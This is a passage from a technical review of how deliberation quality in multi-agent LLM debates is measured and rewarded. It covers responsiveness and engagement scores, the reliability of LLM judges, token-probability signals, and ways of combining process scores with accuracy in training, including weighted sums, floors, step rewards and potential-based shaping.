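Pitre and colleagues first checked whether each score falls when agents break the matching rule of good discussion. They told GPT-4o agents to break one rule at a time in debates on political statements, and recorded how far each score fell. The third column of figures shows one minus the asymmetry, so a fall means more domination.

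| Behaviour the prompt asked for | Engagement | Responsiveness | Inverse asymmetry | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never change position | 81% | 18% | 5% | 22% |
| Ignore the other agents | 21% | 79% | 7% | 19% |
| Agree without evidence | 64% | 31% | 42% | 38% |
| Let one agent dominate | 26% | 34% | 83% | 29% |
| Flip between positions | 58% | 52% | 11% | 55% |
| Converge early | 33% | 27% | 24% | 76% |

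The four scores clearly measure different things. But some of these results were inevitable, since a score that adds up changes of stance must fall when agents stop changing their stance. The third row is more informative. Agents there conformed by agreeing without evidence, and responsiveness fell by only 31%, less than half as much as when agents ignored one another. The first row is odd because responsiveness barely fell, even though agents that never change their stance can't move towards the group. Perhaps the responsiveness score covers only the turns in which an agent changes its stance.

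The next test compared the scores with human preferences. Annotators read pairs of debates on city planning or politics and chose the one with the better deliberation. The debate they chose had the higher average of the four scores in 70 to 75% of pairs, depending on the subject and the model. An LLM judge's overall verdict matched their choice in 56 to 63% of pairs, and using consensus between the agents as the criterion matched it in 51 to 57%. Guessing would match it in 50%. There were 60 pairs for each subject, so these percentages have standard errors of about six points or more.

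The annotators had instructions to consider engagement, responsiveness, fairness of influence and coherence, and to ignore whether they agreed with the outcome. Their judgements were consistent with one another, and the result suggests that the formulas match what readers mean by these words. It can't show that people would have cared about these qualities without the instructions, or that debates with these qualities reach better decisions.

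For evidence about decisions, Pitre and colleagues used 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. They gave the agents complementary roles, such as sceptic, verifier and evidence reader, and replaced distances between stances with simple rules about which answer an agent switches to. The average of the four scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.57 with a correct final answer, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.35 to 0.39 for the LLM judge and 0.17 to 0.20 for consensus. With 100 questions, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.15 to 0.2.

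The process scores seemed most useful when the initial majority was wrong. In those cases, debates with high scores recovered the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for debates with low scores.

Part of that gap comes from how engagement is scored. The engagement score for multiple-choice questions counts answer switches, and a group with a wrong majority usually has to switch answers to recover. A group that never switches therefore scores zero and rarely recovers, whatever the quality of its discussion. As in the puzzle experiments, the judge may also favour reasoning that reaches the right conclusion. A stricter test would compare debates with the same starting answers and the same number of switches, and check whether the better-argued ones end up right more often.

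Accuracy also stopped rising, and sometimes fell, at high values of several scores. Pitre and colleagues suggest that agents can update too much or respond too readily. It may therefore be better to treat low scores as warnings than to try to maximise the scores.

### When conformity counts as responsiveness

One weakness is easy to see in the rules for multiple-choice questions, which use only the agents' answers. They count an update as responsive if the agent switches to an answer that had more support among the other agents than its old one. They credit influence to every agent whose previous answer the switching agent adopts.

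Suppose agent A has the right answer to the pencil problem, 12, and B and C both have 36. There is one round of revision, every message has a quality of 0.8, and the program counts support in the previous round.

| What happens | Final majority | Engagement score | Responsive switches | Influence asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C check A's working and adopt 12 | Right | 0.53 | 0 of 2 | 1 |
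| A gives in and adopts 36 | Wrong | 0.27 | 1 of 1 | 0.37 |

In the successful debate, B's switch to 12 doesn't count as responsive, because its two peers were split between 12 and 36. A's switch to 36 in the failed debate does count, because both of its peers had 36. The successful debate also counts as completely dominated, because B and C followed the one agent that was right, whereas in the failed debate B and C share the credit for misleading A. Only the engagement score is better for the successful debate.

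The majority is usually right on many benchmarks, which may be why responsiveness still correlates with accuracy. Agents tend to move towards the answer most of their peers hold. In a controlled test with GPT-4o, Hao and colleagues gave an agent four peers and varied how many had the right answer. The agent ended up right 14.0% of the time with one right peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A score that rewards moving towards the answer with more support will rate all this as responsive, including the 86% of cases in which the agent had only one right peer and ended up wrong.

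Pitre and colleagues recognise part of the problem, saying that uneven influence can be desirable when one agent knows the answer. They designed the scores for groups of equals with different perspectives, such as stakeholders in a planning dispute. Domination by one agent is therefore a reasonable concern in a simulated town meeting, but rarely in a mathematics debate.

The balance formula is also flawed because, in a three-round debate, it scores agents that move steadily apart at least as high as agents that steadily converge. With steady convergence, the larger step is at least half of the total, so balance can't exceed 0.5. With steady divergence, both $C_{\max}$ and $C_{\text{total}}$ are negative, and balance is never below 0.5. For example, if the standard deviation grows from 1.0 to 1.2 and then to 1.3, the balance is 1 − 0.1/0.3, or 0.67. If nobody moves, the printed formula gives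 1. The real averages are so low that Pitre and colleagues' program may treat these cases differently, but anyone who copies the formula should add a rule for them.

### Movement without influence

All four scores measure A's influence on B by whether B moved towards a position A already held, but B might have moved anyway.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested how often that happens. They gave agents the profiles of Korean citizens and had them discuss policy questions in groups of six, with three agents on each side at the start. In a second condition, called a sealed monologue, the same agents spoke the same number of times, but each could read only its own earlier turns. Across six models, 41 to 50% of agents changed sides in the debates, compared with 39 to 44% in the monologues. For five of the six models, the average final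 split was also nearly the same in both conditions.

Peers had some effect. The final split of a particular group differed between debate and monologue by 0.2 to 0.6 agents more than it differed between two runs of the monologue. But most of the movement came from the agents' own tendency to drift towards one side of each question, whatever their starting positions. Under the influence formula, agents already on that side would count as having persuaded colleagues who had never read their messages.

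A fair measure of influence therefore needs a baseline from agents that reconsider alone, as in the experiment by Hao and colleagues. That baseline depends on how the prompt is worded. When they showed GPT-4o its earlier answers to difficult science questions, it changed 8.8% of them when asked simply to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. Masking a message and recording the change in the next one, as Zhang and colleagues did in training, comes closer to measuring cause, but it requires access to the model's internals.

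Scoring the language of the debate doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent can be polite, give reasons and answer its peers without any prospect of changing its mind. Jang and colleagues had two LLM judges rate the discussions on parts of the Discourse Quality Index. On the 0 to 3 scale for justification, the debates averaged 1.95 and the sealed monologues 2.15. They also ran debates in which either a line in the first prompt restated each agent's position or the agent opened by arguing for it. No agent changed sides in these debates, yet they scored higher than ordinary ones for respect (1.95 against 1.25, out of 2) and for replying to specific points (0.96 against 0.85, out of 1).

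Simpler counts are even easier to satisfy. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) defines a peer-reference rate as the share of turns that name another agent and contain one of the words "agree", "disagree", "challenge" or "support". This rate takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but a conforming agent would write turns like "I agree with Agent B", and these count in full.

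### How far to trust an LLM judge

Most of these measures rely on an LLM judge at some point, including the quality score in Pitre and colleagues' formulas. Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its ratings with those of another judge or a person. They often measure agreement with kappa, which is 1 when the raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

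Jang and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and also had two of their own team rate a sample of 105 turns. On those turns, the kappas were:

| What the raters scored | Two LLM judges | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Appeal to the common good | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Respect | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Replying to a specific earlier point | 0.80 | 0.28 |

Justification is the closest of these measures to sound reasoning, but the LLM judges agreed on it least. Better judges may not fix this, because the two human raters, who used the same written scale, agreed even less. The scale itself may be the problem, since it requires raters to decide whether a short political statement contains a "complete" reason.

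Scores also depend on which model is the judge. GPT-6-sol, which wrote the debates, gave its own justifications an average of 2.75 out of 3, while the two outside judges gave them an average of 1.95, so Jang and colleagues excluded it as a judge. A designer who uses one model for both the agents and the judge could mistake such high scores for good reasoning.

Other researchers report better agreement. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) applied a version of the Discourse Quality Index to discussions between people and found high consistency, including in a manual check of 108 messages. Reliability seems to depend on the material and on how the instructions divide it, so a good result in one study doesn't establish reliability in another.

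Agreement among models can also be misleading. *From DQI to C-DQI* (2026) has language models write the scoring instructions for discourse quality, and treats agreement among several models as a sign that the criteria are reliable. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) collected 105,600 ratings in which three leading models judged the work of 32 others. The judges agreed almost perfectly about which models were better on average (a correlation of 0.99), but less about individual pieces of text (0.72). Giving the judges the same rubric structure alone restored 62% of their total agreement. Some of the agreement between judges may therefore come from the rubric's structure rather than the text they are judging.

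The difference between 0.99 and 0.72 matters for debate. A noisy judge can still rank two pipelines correctly if it reads thousands of messages from each, because random errors average out, although errors that all judges share, such as a preference for longer text, remain. Random errors can't average out when a judge rewards a single turn or gives a verdict on a single debate. The same study found that judges were least consistent about the best work, which makes them a weak guide for improving a pipeline that is already good.

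Judges can also be tested on known errors, which doesn't depend on agreement. *C2-Faith* (2026) takes step-by-step solutions and either changes a step so that it no longer follows or deletes steps. Judges were much worse at locating the changed step than at detecting that there was one, and they consistently overrated solutions with missing steps. Missing steps are common when one agent adopts another's conclusion and writes a short justification for it, so a judge may well give that agent too much credit.

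A judge's own ability also limits how reliable its scores are. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that a model which can't tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to judge the reasoning reliably, since checking every step is usually harder than checking the result. This is plausible for most reasoning, but in mathematics a judge may be able to confirm that one line follows from another without being able to solve the problem. Still, the argument suggests that judge scores will be least reliable on questions near the limit of what models can do, where an answer key is also hardest to obtain.

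### Token probabilities as a second signal

A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each. If these probabilities fall when the reasoning goes wrong, they could be used to detect faulty reasoning without a judge. Keramati and colleagues examined this idea in debates about student essays.

One agent, the Constructor, argues that an essay deserves a score in a certain range. Another, the Auditor, looks for weaknesses in that argument, and a third agent reads both and assigns the score. The debaters run on GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5-mini rates each of their messages from 1 to 3 on instructions, justification and evidence, then adds the three ratings. If it finds a critical failure, such as invented evidence or a major contradiction, the total becomes 0.

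A third of the total score measures how well an agent follows instructions rather than how well it reasons. An agent that keeps to its role but gives vague and unsupported reasons gets 5 (3 + 1 + 1), and one that argues moderately well but breaks a minor rule can also get 5 (1 + 2 + 2).

Keramati and colleagues recorded the probability of every token and summarised it in many ways, such as the average over the first part of a message or the variation near its end. They then compared these summaries with the judge's ratings:

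| Judge's rating | Constructor | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (rank correlation) | 0.384 | 0.170 |
| Justification (rank correlation) | 0.319 | 0.231 |
| Evidence (rank correlation) | 0.289 | 0.103 |
| Critical failure (AUROC) | 0.804 | 0.634 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a signal separates two groups. Here, it is the probability that the signal marks a randomly chosen message with a critical failure as more suspicious than a randomly chosen message without one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Token probabilities score about 0.80 for the Constructor and about 0.63 for the Auditor.

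Even an AUROC of 0.80 can mean many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages contain a critical failure. The detector might catch 40 of them and also flag about 330 of the 950 sound messages, so roughly one alarm in nine would be real. That may be good enough for deciding which messages a person should read first, but not for rejecting messages automatically.

The lower figure for the Auditor is awkward because designers most need to trust the agent that checks the work. Keramati and colleagues suggest that supporting arguments are predictable, while a critic can choose among many possible objections. An excellent objection might have a low probability only because few writers would have thought of it.

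The published figures are probably too high. Each averages the best results from two sets of essays, picked from all the summaries tried, and the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is. A designer would have to choose one summary in advance and test it on new essays. The figures also measure agreement with a single LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, so detecting a kind of error that the judge overlooks does not improve a signal's score.

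Keramati and colleagues have so far tested only essay scoring, one of three planned domains. They still plan to test mathematics and factual questions, where an answer key would let them check the judge, and to compare several judges. The results so far connect token probabilities with judged quality, but don't connect either with the accuracy of the final score.

### Asking agents before and after

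Some measures assess how a discussion changes its contents or its participants, rather than rating the messages. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), for example, splits a discussion into individual facts and viewpoints and tracks which survive. It reports that agents can converge while losing both, and the final answer doesn't show this loss.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, uses a survey from political science called the Deliberative Reason Index. Before and after the discussion, each participant rates a list of considerations, such as "this would hurt small businesses", and ranks a few policies. For every pair of participants $i$ and $j$, a program calculates how similar their ratings are, $\rho(C_i, C_j)$, and how similar their rankings are, $\rho(P_i, P_j)$. With $n_p$ pairs,

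$$\text{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{(i,j)} \big\lvert\, \rho(C_i, C_j) - \rho(P_i, P_j)\,\big\rvert.$$

The index is 1 when two people's concerns are as similar as their policy rankings (for example, 0.8 on both). This holds even if both similarities are low, because the two people at least share an understanding of how the concerns bear on the decision. If their concerns are similar (0.8) but their rankings are not (0.2), the index is 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2. Agreement on the policy does not raise the index by itself, so copying a peer's conclusion without its reasons can lower it.

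Flechtner compared human citizens' assemblies with groups of five agents on the same 12 topics. The agents' discussions averaged 2.94 out of 4 on an automated version of the Discourse Quality Index, almost the same as the 2.98 for a human deliberation on another topic. On the Deliberative Reason Index, the human groups improved by 0.099. The agents improved by 0.029 when their instructions explained what good deliberation requires, but the uncertainty range across topics includes zero.

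The small gain doesn't prove that the agents reasoned badly, because their starting opinions were only about a third as far apart as people's, and agents that already connect concerns with policies in the same way have little to learn from one another. Flechtner tried to rule out this explanation in a pilot of 60 discussions by giving the agents value profiles based on real participants. Their starting opinions were then further apart than people's, but the index still didn't rise. The agents' concerns converged but their policy rankings did not, whereas in the human groups the rankings had converged more than the concerns.

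## Ways to add process criteria to the objective

A designer with a process score, even a rough one, still needs a rule for weighing it against accuracy, and the choice of rule can change which pipeline the designer selects from the same scores.

### Four rules for combining two scores

Suppose an optimiser has found three pipelines, each with an accuracy and a process score between 0 and 1. The numbers are invented.

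| | Accuracy | Process score |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline 1 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Pipeline 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Pipeline 3 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

An accuracy-only objective picks pipeline 1. A weighted sum may not:

$$\max_{W}\; \text{acc}(W) + \lambda\,\text{proc}(W).$$

Pipeline 2 overtakes pipeline 1 when $0.80 + 0.60\lambda > 0.82 + 0.30\lambda$, or when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.02/0.30 (about 0.067). Pipeline 3 overtakes pipeline 2 when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.10/0.30 (about 0.333).

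The weight $\lambda$ is hard to choose because a process score has no natural unit. Suppose a new judge ranks the pipelines in the same order, but its scores are only half as far apart. Both thresholds then double, and a weight of 0.1, which used to pick pipeline 2, picks pipeline 1 again.

A floor avoids this trade by setting a minimum process score $c$:

$$\max_{W}\; \text{acc}(W) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{proc}(W) \ge c.$$

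A floor of 0.5 excludes pipeline 1 and picks pipeline 2. A floor of 0.65 excludes pipelines 1 and 2 and picks pipeline 3, which is ten points less accurate than pipeline 2. Pipelines get no credit for scoring above the floor, which suits scores that work better as warnings than as targets. A floor can also pick compromises that a weighted sum never would. If the search found a fourth pipeline with an accuracy of 0.75 and a process score of 0.70, the floor of 0.65 would pick it, but no value of $\lambda$ would, because pipeline 2 or pipeline 3 always has a higher total.

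Process can also serve as a tie-breaker between equally accurate pipelines. Exact ties are rare, so the designer needs to set a margin within which pipelines count as tied. With a margin of three points, pipelines 1 and 2 are tied, and pipeline 2 wins on its process score. This margin is reasonable for a tuning set of 150 questions because it roughly matches the standard error. The program should measure the margin from the best accuracy found so far. If it compares each new pipeline only with the last winner, accuracy can slide from 0.82 to 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76, because each drop is within the margin.

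The last rule gives process credit only for right answers:

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}\,[\,y_W(q) = a^{*}(q)\,]\,\big(1 + \lambda\,\text{proc}_W(q)\big).$$

A persuasive argument for a wrong answer then scores zero, as does an otherwise sound argument with an error in its last line. If each pipeline's process score is the same on right and wrong answers, pipeline 2 wins once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.085. Pipeline 3 needs a $\lambda$ above 0.667, twice the threshold under the plain weighted sum, because it loses the process credit on the 30% of questions it gets wrong.

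In reinforcement learning with GRPO, a small weight can have a large effect, because the method divides rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts at a question are right, and four have a process score of 1 and four a score of 0. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the rewards are 1.1 and 1.0, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the advantages are +1 and −1. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the advantages are still +1 and −1. So when all attempts are right, the process score determines what the model learns from the question, however small its weight. Under the plain weighted sum, the same happens when all attempts are wrong, and training then reinforces the best-presented wrong answers, which can be prevented by giving process credit only for right answers.

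### Weighted sums in existing systems

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMA*, train two agents with a weighted sum of three terms:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda_{\text{token}}\,R_{\text{token}} + \lambda_{\text{loss}}\,\frac{1}{R_{\text{loss}}}.$$

The first term scores the final answer. The second is the conversation's length divided by that of the longest one sampled for the same question. The third measures readability, since $R_{\text{loss}}$ is low when the original model assigns a high probability to the wording. This term discourages agents from developing codes that people can't follow, as they often did in older reinforcement learning research. A program ranks sampled conversations by $R$, and the model trains on the better ones. To build the first training set, the program also discards conversations below a minimum task score, so OPTIMA does use a floor, but on accuracy.

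In the debate tasks, one agent solves the problem and the other criticises the solution. On ARC-C, a set of school science questions, the trained agents scored 77.1% with an average of 88 tokens per question, while an untrained debate scored 71.4% with 478. When Chen and colleagues removed the token penalty, the conversations became four times as long and accuracy changed by only 0.2 points. Removing the readability term lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, but it lowered F1 by 7.5 points on a task in which each agent held part of the information needed. Without the term, messages often became so short that they left out necessary facts.

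Readability therefore helps agents pass on information, but it is a poor measure of soundness, because a fluent false argument can score well and a correct proof in unusual notation can score badly. The token penalty may even discourage agents from engaging with a peer's argument, because answering it takes more words than accepting its conclusion.

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explicitly reward debate quality in *Learning to Adjudicate*. Their system, CADRE, judges how well a product matches a shopper's search by choosing one of seven labels. Three expert agents separately examine the product's attributes, the shopper's intent and the platform's rules. If their labels differ, another agent, the Verifier, writes one question to each expert. The experts revise their reports, and the Verifier decides. Training changes only the Verifier.

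The Verifier earns up to 1 for its verdict, most of it for the right label. If there was a debate, it can earn up to 0.2 more:

- It earns 0.05 if its first judgement was right.
- It earns up to 0.05 for specific questions. A question counts as specific if it has more than 60 characters and repeats a word of at least four characters from the search or the product's title.
- It earns up to 0.1 for the experts' revisions. On a scale where a correction counts as 1, an expert that stays right counts as 0.3, one that stays wrong as 0, and one that gives up a right label as −1.

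A question can pass the specificity test without addressing anything in the expert's argument, and a revision counts as good whenever it ends on the right label, whatever the reason. The penalty for revealing a verdict comes closer to encouraging engagement. The Verifier loses 0.1 if a question reveals its verdict, which makes it harder for the experts to conform.

CADRE labelled 83.34% of the test items correctly. Without the debate reward, it scored 82.67%, slightly below the 83.11% of a version that held no debates. Debate therefore helped only when training also rewarded its quality, although differences this small could change if Shu and colleagues repeated the training.

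They also use process as a tie-breaker. A program saves up to eight of the 16 attempts at each item for later training. It accepts only attempts with exactly the right label, then ranks them by total reward, so the reasoning and debate terms determine the order.

### Rewards for single steps

A score for a whole conversation doesn't show which step was responsible for it. The best-known early work on rewarding steps is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), in which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a reward model on human labels for individual steps of mathematical solutions. Uesato and colleagues had compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers a year earlier. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) says that models that score steps get better results than models that score only outcomes, especially in mathematics, but that evaluating steps is more complex.

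Human labels are expensive, so later researchers automated the labelling. Math-Shepherd (2024) continues a partial solution many times and labels the latest step by whether the continuations reach the right answer. This measures how useful a step is rather than whether it is true, so a false step can get a good label if the model usually recovers from it.

Zhang and Xiong (2025), in *Debate4MATH*, produce the labels through debate.

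1. A program takes one step from an official solution to a mathematics problem.
2. One agent argues that the step is correct or useful, and another argues that it is wrong or useless. They debate for two rounds.
3. A judge picks the winner and states its confidence. The winner's position becomes the label.

In one example, the problem is to find the values of $k$ for which the equation $\frac{x}{x+1} + \frac{x}{x+2} = kx$ has exactly two roots. The step under debate is that $k = 0$ works, because the roots are then 0 and −3/2. This is correct, but the second agent had to argue against it. The judge sided with the first agent with 85% confidence.

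Zhang and Xiong labelled 46,290 steps this way and trained a reward model on the debates. They then used its scores to train Llama-3-8B, and compared the reward model with others on 500 competition problems. The untrained model scored 24.0% without any verifier.

| Reward model | Untrained model, with the reward model as a verifier | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Scores final answers | 27.4% | 28.0% |
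| Scores steps | 30.6% | 35.4% |
| Math-Shepherd | 31.9% | 42.9% |
| Debate4MATH | 25.8% | 45.1% |

The debate-based model led to the best results after training, but it was the weakest verifier (first column), which contradicts Zhang and Xiong's claim that it consistently outperforms the others. Its 17-point lead over scoring final answers after training is larger than the margin of error, but its two-point lead over Math-Shepherd is within it.

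Of the systems described so far, Debate4MATH comes closest to rewarding soundness, because it labels each step separately. But the label doesn't distinguish whether a step is true from whether it is useful. Official solutions also contain few false steps, so a negative label must often mean "unhelpful" or be a mistake by the judge. Debate4MATH doesn't reward engagement, because the debate takes place inside the reward model and the model it trains solves problems alone.

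Li, Ren and Yan (2026), in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, apply step rewards to teams. A "coach" model scores each action from 0 to 10, based on the agent's role, the material it had read and the output of any tools. The coach tackles the credit assignment problem by tracing failures to the agent responsible. If an agent fails because a file is missing, for example, the low score goes to the agent that should have produced the file. With the larger of two small models, a three-agent team improved from 49.2% to 66.7% on AIME 2025. The 66.7% is probably somewhat too high, since it is the best of several measurements during training and the test has only 30 problems. The coach in this study judged how sensible an action was in context, but a coach could also be told to score soundness or engagement.

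Adding up step rewards can also distort behaviour, because repeated bonuses can favour longer runs (*When LLM Reward Design Fails*, 2026). For example, five mediocre steps at 0.5 each earn 2.5, while two excellent steps at 0.9 each earn 1.8.

Some step rewards depend entirely on answers. In *MasHost Builds It All*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a program to build a team for each question. It adds one agent at a time, chooses the agent's role and connections, and can delete the latest agent or stop. The finished team earns 1 minus a charge for tokens if its answer is right, and −1 if it is wrong. A second reward, meant to make the team's structure "rational", depends on the team's interim answer after each change:

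| Interim answer | Reward at step $t$ |
|---|---|
| Changes from wrong to right | 1 |
| Changes from right to wrong | −1 |
| Stays right | $e^{-t}$ |
| Stays wrong during the first three steps | 0 |
| Stays wrong after that | −0.1 for each step beyond the third |

The grace period protects agents that do useful groundwork, such as dividing up the task, before the team can find the answer. When Yang and colleagues removed it, teams shrank and accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 93.23% to 91.17%. A grace period could similarly protect discussion that takes several rounds to pay off. But the structural reward doesn't depend on the content of messages, so it measures neither soundness nor engagement. Yang and colleagues also found that agents with roles unrelated to a question could still answer it well. They addressed this by specifying in each agent's role prompt what kinds of question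 it should help with.

*Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) uses a similar reward to decide which agents should read one another's messages. Keeping a link earns $2a$ if the receiving agent's answer changes from wrong to right, and −$2a$ if it changes from right to wrong, where $a$ is larger in later rounds. If a right answer stays right, cutting the link earns $a$, while keeping it earns at most $a$. The reward therefore never favours further discussion of a right answer, even if the reasoning behind it is faulty.

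### Why potential-based shaping leaves the goal unchanged

Designers can also use a process score to speed up learning without changing what counts as success. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this with a method called potential-based shaping. In a debate, the state $s$ is the conversation so far. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, which can be any estimate of how promising that state is, and adds a bonus for each move from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$:

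$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much later rewards count, and is 1 if they count in full. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the potential must be zero at the end of a task of finite length.

In the two endings of the pencil problem, agent C either checks A's working or copies the majority. Let $\Phi$ be a judge's score for the reasoning so far, and let $\gamma = 1$.

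| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | End | Sum of bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential if C checks A's working | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | |
| Bonuses | | +0.3 | +0.4 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Potential if C copies | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | |
| Bonuses | | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

The bonuses always add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, because every potential except the first is added once and subtracted once. Both debates reach the right answer, so both earn 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. C gets an earlier signal that checking was promising, which can help training, but the last bonus cancels that credit.

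The theorem guarantees that adding the bonus doesn't change which policies are best. If accuracy is the goal and copying is as accurate as checking, shaping can't make checking the better policy. Shaping therefore can't make sound reasoning valuable for its own sake, though it can help agents discover sound reasoning that raises accuracy. The guarantee covers only the best possible policies, and real training stops before reaching them, so shaping may still affect which behaviour a model ends up with.

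*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task. This is a danger for a designer who wants only accuracy, but one who also wants sound reasoning needs a bonus that can change which policy is best.

Leaving out the final zero creates such a bonus. In the pencil example, checking would then earn 1 + 0.7 and copying 1 + 0.1. The total reward is then a weighted sum of accuracy and the final process score, minus a constant. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) presents a reward for reasoning quality as potential-based shaping, but the bonus for a complete response equals the quality score of the finished reasoning. On that description, the usual guarantee doesn't apply, and the bonus can change which responses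 are best.

The same arithmetic applies to part of MasHost's structural reward. If $\Phi$ is 1 when the interim answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the rewards of +1 and −1 are differences in potential. Without discounting, the rewards for a team that starts wrong add up to 1 if it ends right and 0 if it ends wrong, so they mostly give the final answer extra weight.

Shaping also needs a training method that credits each turn separately. Under GRPO, all attempts at a question start from the same state, so each attempt's bonuses add up to the same constant, and subtracting the mean removes it. *TACO* (2026) uses a difference in potential to train agents that call tools, but applies it to whole attempts under GRPO. It therefore cites the theorem as support for the form of its bonus, not as a full guarantee.

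### Objectives for questions without an answer key

On many questions, there is no accuracy to combine with a process score. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, study questions on which a better argument could in principle defeat any position. Each agent records its thesis, claims, evidence and assumptions, and gives a strength between 0 and 1 to everything except the thesis. The agent then tries to maximise the strength of its thesis,

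$$s_\theta = \bar{s}\,\cdot\,\frac{n}{n+1},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average strength of its $n$ claims. Three claims with a strength of 0.8 give a thesis strength of 0.6. A fourth claim with the same strength raises it to 0.64, while a fourth claim with a strength of 0.6 leaves it at 0.6.

No claim can be stronger than the weakest item that supports it, so a successful attack on one assumption lowers the strength of every claim that rests on it. This score comes closer to measuring soundness than token counts or readability do, because it depends on how the parts of the argument support one another. But the agents choose the underlying strengths themselves, so Giovannelli and Kent rely on cross-examination by other agents to expose inflated values.

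### Requiring engagement in the procedure

A designer can also keep the same objective and change how agents work, for example by using process scores only to direct the search. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) uses these scores to decide where to allocate a limited number of training attempts, while the reward still depends on the outcome.

Another way is to make engagement a step of the debate. Bao and colleagues do this in TrueMAD, which needs no training. Their main experiments use four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B and five rounds. The copies answer separately in the first round, and each later round has three stages.

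1. Every agent's latest answer goes to all the others, as in a standard debate.
2. Each agent writes advice to each of the other three about that agent's reasoning. It can support a step, point out an error, refine an argument or ask a question.
3. Each agent revises its answer after reading the shared answers and the three pieces of advice addressed to it. It is free to reject the advice.

The second stage produces 12 messages before each of the four revisions. A debate therefore takes 68 model calls instead of 20, and some of the benefit could come from the extra computation. To test this, Bao and colleagues ran two controls with the same number of extra calls. In one, the model wrote 12 general notes on the whole set of answers, and a program gave each agent three of them at random. In the other, each agent wrote three criticisms of its own answer. They also tested a standard debate with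 a prompt that asked agents to evaluate one another's answers. The table shows the average agent's accuracy after the last round:

| Method | AIME 2024–2026 | GPQA-Diamond | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard debate | 29.81% | 54.12% | 77.88% | 53.94% |
| Prompt to evaluate peers | 30.37% | 55.26% | 77.96% | 54.53% |
| General notes | 31.48% | 56.40% | 77.08% | 54.99% |
| Self-criticism | 33.33% | 54.55% | 75.21% | 54.36% |
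| TrueMAD | 35.37% | 58.00% | 79.29% | 57.55% |

GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions. Compared with standard debate, TrueMAD raised the average agent's accuracy by 3.62 points and the majority vote's by 3.52. It beat the general notes by 2.57 points and self-criticism by 3.19, so extra calls alone seem to explain less than a third of the gain.

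Each method started from its own first answers and was run only three times, with a standard deviation of up to 2.5 points on AIME. Bao and colleagues therefore describe the comparison with the controls as supporting evidence rather than proof. They didn't compare TrueMAD with a vote among 68 independent answers, which would show whether the debate was worth the computation it used.

TrueMAD's gains came mostly from hard questions, where at most one of the four agents was right at first. On these questions, the share of right final answers rose from 7.6% to 14.7% on AIME, from 9.8% to 17.2% on GPQA-Diamond and from 6.6% to 15.7% on TruthfulQA, so most agents still ended up wrong. When at least three agents were right at first, TrueMAD made little difference.

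Bao and colleagues also measured the discussion itself. An LLM judge rated "rebuttal precision" from 1 to 10, with high scores for replies that locate a specific error and explain why it matters. The other measures use the answer key. The correction ratio divides the chance that a wrong agent becomes right by the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. Majority escape is the rate at which agents leave a wrong majority, minus the rate at which they leave a right one. The last measure is how often a lone right agent has company in the next round. Each cell gives the result for standard debate, then for TrueMAD:

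| Measure | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal precision | 3.16, 3.82 | 3.86, 4.86 | 3.84, 5.42 |
| Correction ratio | 0.85, 1.96 | 1.28, 1.65 | 4.31, 4.81 |
| Majority escape (points) | 4.6, 7.1 | 3.7, 6.6 | 2.1, 8.8 |
| Lone right agent gains company | 25.0%, 55.0% | 25.4%, 32.4% | 14.1%, 25.0% |

The correction ratio on AIME shows the clearest change. In standard debate, an agent with the right answer was more likely to give it up than an agent with a wrong answer was to correct it. With directed advice, agents became about twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to give up a right one.

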